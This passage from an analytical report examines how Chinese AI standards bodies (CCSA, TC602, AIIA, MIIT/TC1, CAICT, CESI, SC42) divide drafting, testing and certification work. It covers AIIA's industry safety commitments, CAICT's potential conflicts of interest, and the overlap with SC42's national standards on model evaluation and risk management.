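CCSA has a more formal arrangement, called conformity verification. In 2024 it authorised CAICT's institute for cloud computing and big data to test organisations against a CCSA group standard, the maturity model for database operations management (数据库运维管理能力成熟度模型). This is neither an AI standard nor an AIIA specification, but it is an unusually clear example of how the roles are divided. CCSA owns the standard and authorises the testing, CAICT does the testing, and the organisation receives a level and a certificate.

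The standard covers an organisation's technical tools, staff skills and procedures. SSE Infonet (上证所信息网络有限公司), an information company of the Shanghai Stock Exchange, was in the first batch to pass and reached level four, which CCSA's newsletter describes as a high level. Nan Xinsheng presented the certificate as CCSA's deputy secretary-general at a database conference on 16 July 2024. Nan is also vice chair of TC602, so at least one senior figure in the AI work knows this model well.

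CCSA called the certificate the first of its kind for a database group standard, and said such testing was a way to explore how to get standards used and improve products. By then it had completed 41 database standards, some of them on databases built on large AI models. CCSA could plausibly authorise testing against those too, but the newsletter mentions authorisation only for the operations standard. It is not clear whether CCSA has since licensed an AI group standard in this way.

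An AI company's certificate under this scheme would refer to a numbered text that CCSA controls, and CCSA could in principle authorise a second tester. A rating against an AIIA specification instead depends on an alliance whose secretariat is housed in the testing organisation.

### The safety commitments

AIIA has also asked companies to make promises about testing. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which CAICT had drafted through the alliance. The six commitments cover risk management, model testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research into frontier safety.

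Under the second commitment, companies promise to have specialists test their models before each release or update, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. For large models, they are to prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The text specifies no benchmark, outside tester or minimum score, so a company could keep this promise using only its own tests. It need not publish the results, although the fifth commitment requires it to describe a model's abilities, limits and risks.

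Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares the text with the commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Both call for red-teaming and transparency, sometimes in identical language. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure security, and a specific line on open-source models. But it does not include the central commitment of the Seoul version, that companies define unacceptable levels of risk in advance and say what they will do if a model reaches them. The first Chinese commitment does mention "realistic safety risk baselines", but it leaves each company to decide what these are.

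Twenty-two companies had signed the commitments by January 2026. In July 2025, eighteen disclosed their practices under the six headings, by CAICT's count. That is a good response rate for a voluntary scheme, but CAICT's summary is weak evidence of compliance because it calls the disclosures "responsible" practice without giving any test results from them. That month, CAICT and other institutions also restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was absent from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025).

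Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all signed the commitments, but 11 of their 15 models were rated medium or high risk in the coding results. These results show that signing is a poor guide to how a model will perform. They don't prove that any of the companies broke a commitment, since the text sets no acceptable level of risk and the companies may have tested the models thoroughly before release.

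The commitments cite no standard. Two of MIIT/TC1's projects cover similar topics: the planned standard on safety benchmark methods, and 2024-1353T-YD, on the ability to manage risks from AI systems. The committee's safety group also published a guide in July 2025 listing seven areas for future standards, including data security and model security. If MIIT approves these standards, AIIA could ask signatories to test against them, which would give outsiders a way to check the signatories' general promises. Neither AIIA nor MIIT has announced such a requirement.

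## Where do the two bodies overlap, and who checks the work?

CCSA's AI committee, TC602, and AIIA cover nearly the same subjects, and both feed work to the ministry's committee, MIIT/TC1. MIIT checks industry standards before it approves them, but there is little evidence that anyone outside CAICT checks the results of CAICT's tests.

### Who does what

| | AIIA | TC602 | MIIT/TC1 | CAICT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
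| Proposing | Collects members' needs; starts its own specifications | Collects pre-standardization papers | Puts projects to the ministry | Proposes projects, including at the ITU |
| Drafting | Writes alliance specifications | Does early research and drafting | Writes industry standards | Takes part; its share of the text is not established |
| Reviewing | Procedure not established | Does preliminary review, coordinated with MIIT/TC1 | Reviews drafts in working groups | Supports review as MIIT/TC1's secretariat |
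| Approving | Approves its own specifications | CCSA approves group standards; TC602's own say is not established | MIIT gives final approval | No formal role |
| Testing | Helps build benchmarks | None known | None known | Runs the tests |
| Certifying | Not established | Not established for AI | None known | Issues ratings and certificates |

CAICT takes part in every stage except approval. TC602's role is the least documented, particularly how a text passes from the committee to CCSA for approval as a group standard.

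### Shared people, groups and subjects

Two of MIIT/TC1's seven officers come from CAICT, according to SESEC's *China’s AI Policies, Regulations and Standards as of 2025* (2025). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is executive vice chair. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute and heads AIIA's general group, is secretary-general. Wei is also a full committee member, so presumably has a say in its decisions as well as running its office. Under MIIT's founding plan, CAICT is responsible for the secretariat's working conditions and supporting funds.

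The main link on CCSA's side is Wen Ku, who chairs the association and advises MIIT/TC1. SESEC does not say who runs TC602's secretariat. CAICT is an obvious candidate given its other roles, but that is a guess.

The working groups match closely. TC602 has seven groups for particular industries: finance, government, energy, cars, tourism, medicine and software. AIIA had a group for each of these by November 2024. Both bodies also have groups for data, computing infrastructure, embodied AI, and safety and ethics. TC602's group on intelligent products and services had no clear equivalent in AIIA until the alliance opened one on intelligent terminals in April 2026. AIIA covers more fields, with groups for auditing, petrochemicals, media and scientific research that TC602 lacks.

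The member companies are harder to compare because SESEC gives no membership list for TC602. The overlap between AIIA and MIIT/TC1 is easier to see, since Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all have staff on the committee and signed AIIA's safety commitments. Huawei's member, You Fang, directs its standardization department, and Alibaba's, Judy Zhu Hongru, is responsible for standards at its cloud business, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). At these companies, the same standards staff could easily work on a subject first in the alliance and then in the ministry's committee.

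In April 2026, Wei listed MIIT/TC1's main subjects as embodied AI, large-model evaluation, safety governance and the boundaries of the AI industry. AIIA also works on the first three. SESEC reported in 2024 that the alliance was developing standards on risk management, ethics and trustworthy research and development, besides its security specifications. AIIA was also planning documents on agents, including one for the car industry. TC602 has no group named for agents, so its share of that work is unclear.

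### The case for the arrangement

Wen argues that having two committees makes sense because TC602 has contacts across many industries, while MIIT/TC1 knows more precisely what specialist fields need. According to SESEC, the committees held technical seminars, studied which standards companies wanted and promoted pilot projects during their joint standards week in July 2025. Such early coordination could stop two groups from writing the same document.

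The other main advantage is speed. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, told MIIT/TC1 in December 2025 that standards work should be "fast, superior, and strong". CAICT's role in both AIIA and MIIT/TC1 should help speed it up. MIIT/TC1 has also released an AI tool that checks drafts for missing elements, and a database of about 840 international and 200 domestic AI standards, which should make duplicates easier to find.

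In April 2026, experts reviewed another committee's proposed national document on a common programming model for different kinds of AI chip. The feedback was overwhelmingly negative because many major chip makers could not meet the requirements, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). A trial among alliance members might have exposed the problem sooner, though an ordinary review did catch it before publication.

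The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from the committees' own description of their work. Wen has a position in both organisations. Neither organisation has published figures on time saved or duplicate projects avoided. The division of labour is plausible, but the near-identical lists of working groups suggest that it is less clear in practice than Wen describes.

### Can CAICT check its own work?

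CAICT helps write standards, runs the office of the committee that reviews them, and tests companies against them. It could therefore favour requirements that suit its existing tests. It could also be lenient, because the companies it tests are often members of the alliance it manages and want results they can advertise.

Neither SESEC nor *Chinese AISI Counterparts* accuses CAICT of doing this, but the objection follows from the roles they describe. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats the MIIT key laboratory that does some of the testing as not meaningfully distinct from CAICT, so the laboratory's separate name is not evidence that anyone other than CAICT checks the work.

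MIIT's approval is the strongest safeguard against bias, but CAICT also has to work with committee members from companies and universities, who can object to a biased requirement. One of the vice chairs is Liu Xiangang of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), CAICT's main rival in AI standards. But the members review the text of a standard, so a buyer can't learn from their review whether CAICT later scored a particular product fairly.

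There is much less evidence on the testing itself. The chapter on CAICT in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives no fees, appeals procedure or failure rates. Failure rates would be especially useful, because a top rating means little if nearly every applicant gets one. For the first robot benchmark, SESEC reports how many companies completed the evaluation, but not how many started it or did badly.

CAICT publishes some unfavourable results, as it did for coding models, which suggests that it does not always flatter the industry. But most of those results were anonymous, so they did little harm to individual companies. A rating that a company pays for or uses in its marketing may create different pressures, and the coding test is not good evidence about those.

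CAICT's methods are only partly open. It has published the categories and scoring rules of its safety benchmark, but no industry standard backs them, and no outside laboratory is known to have repeated the tests. SESEC says that in 2024 AIIA was working with AI safety institutes in Singapore and Britain on mutual recognition of benchmarks, but reports no agreement. Mutual recognition would give a foreign institute a reason to examine CAICT's methods closely.

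CAICT's role in testing may also grow. In February 2026, Yu proposed that AIIA set up a national testing and validation platform, according to SESEC. The proposal leaves open who would run the platform and whether other laboratories could use it to check CAICT's results.

The objection therefore describes CAICT's incentives accurately, but there is no documented case of CAICT distorting a standard or a score. Publishing failure rates and letting a second laboratory repeat a sample of tests would address most of the objection without removing CAICT from the drafting.

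### Competition with SC42

CESI hosts the secretariat of SAC/TC28/SC42, the national AI subcommittee that SAC approved in March 2020. SC42 mainly writes national standards and is the Chinese counterpart of the international ISO/IEC committee on AI. In September 2025 it had 602 member organisations and 27 working groups. MIIT/TC1 has attracted more organisations, but SC42 is older and has published national standards on several of the same subjects.

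| Subject | AIIA or MIIT/TC1 | SC42 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large-model evaluation | Fangsheng; industry standard project 2024-1334T-YD | GB/T 45288, parts 1 to 3 |
| Agents | AIIA specifications on agent platforms and particular uses | GB/Z 185-2026, on connecting agents |
| Embodied AI | Industry standard project 2024-1328T-YD, on benchmark methods | Projects on grading robots' intelligence and on data quality |
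| Safety governance | Industry standard project 2024-1353T-YD, on managing AI risks | GB/T 46347-2025, on managing AI risks |

The code GB/Z marks a non-binding national guidance document. SC42 uses these documents for technology that is still changing quickly. SESEC expects some to become formal national standards, so an early guidance document can give a committee a head start on the formal standard.

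SC42 also works on industry standards, which makes its boundary with MIIT/TC1 less clear. Its project on collecting data for embodied AI is numbered 2024-1326T-SJ, two before MIIT/TC1's robot benchmark, 2024-1328T-YD. SJ is the code for electronics and YD is the code for communications, so MIIT has probably divided related AI projects between these two older sectors.

The most direct overlap is in testing large models. SC42's standard on the subject, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), lists CESI first among its drafters and does not list CAICT. Its cover dates it 28 February 2025, while SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) gives 29 December, probably by mistake. CAICT's equivalent industry standard has been slower to appear.

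The national standard requires at least 200 test items for each capability and takes the average of three runs. For tasks such as summarising, people score the answers from one to five on eight criteria, including truthfulness and harmfulness. Harmful content includes anything that conflicts with China's "core socialist values". The standard requires a model to pass the basic tests before it takes the advanced ones, but sets no pass mark. It also contains no question bank, so testers have to assemble their own, and two laboratories could both follow the standard and still reach different results.

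CESI combines the same roles as CAICT. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) describes LMBench, CESI's own benchmark, which it had used to evaluate models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Inspur and China Mobile. CESI then drew up a "whitelist" of general models in its work for state-owned enterprises. All five of those companies, or their subsidiaries, also helped draft the national testing standard. Moving the tests from CAICT to CESI would therefore not resolve the objection about independence.

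CESI is also testing how well organisations manage AI risks. It has announced pilot assessments under GB/T 46347-2025 in software, internet services, finance and defence. SESEC warns that such assessments could in practice become a condition of doing business with state-linked or large private firms. If MIIT/TC1 finishes its own standard on the subject, a company might have to pass two similar assessments.

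SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* concludes that relations between MIIT/TC1 and SC42 could become more dynamic, with "possibly competition". By April 2026 SESEC was describing an intensifying standards race within China. It also saw the guidance documents from SC42's chip groups as partly an attempt to get ahead of other committees. SESEC is an outside observer, but the overlapping projects support its interpretation.

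The rivalry has limits because MIIT has authority over both sides. It administers TC28, SC42's parent committee, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). MIIT vice minister Xiong Jijun chairs TC28, according to SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026). Liu, the vice chair of MIIT/TC1 from CESI, is TC28's secretary-general. The two institutes also cooperate. In June 2026, CAICT experts joined a TC28 review of standards for grading AI devices. A separate national group is supposed to coordinate the content of AI standards across committees.

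MIIT could therefore settle a serious conflict between the committees. Competition is more likely over whose tests companies and state buyers use. That could be useful, since a buyer who doubts a CAICT rating might compare it with CESI's results. But neither institute is known to audit the other, and no published study compares their scores for the same models.

CAICT works mainly through the ITU, while CESI is more active in ISO/IEC. By CESI's count in July 2025, China had led 96 of the 100 standards from the ITU group on AI and multimedia, but only 9 of the 81 from the ISO/IEC committee on AI. CAICT's ITU standards are therefore weaker evidence of agreement among countries than their international status suggests.
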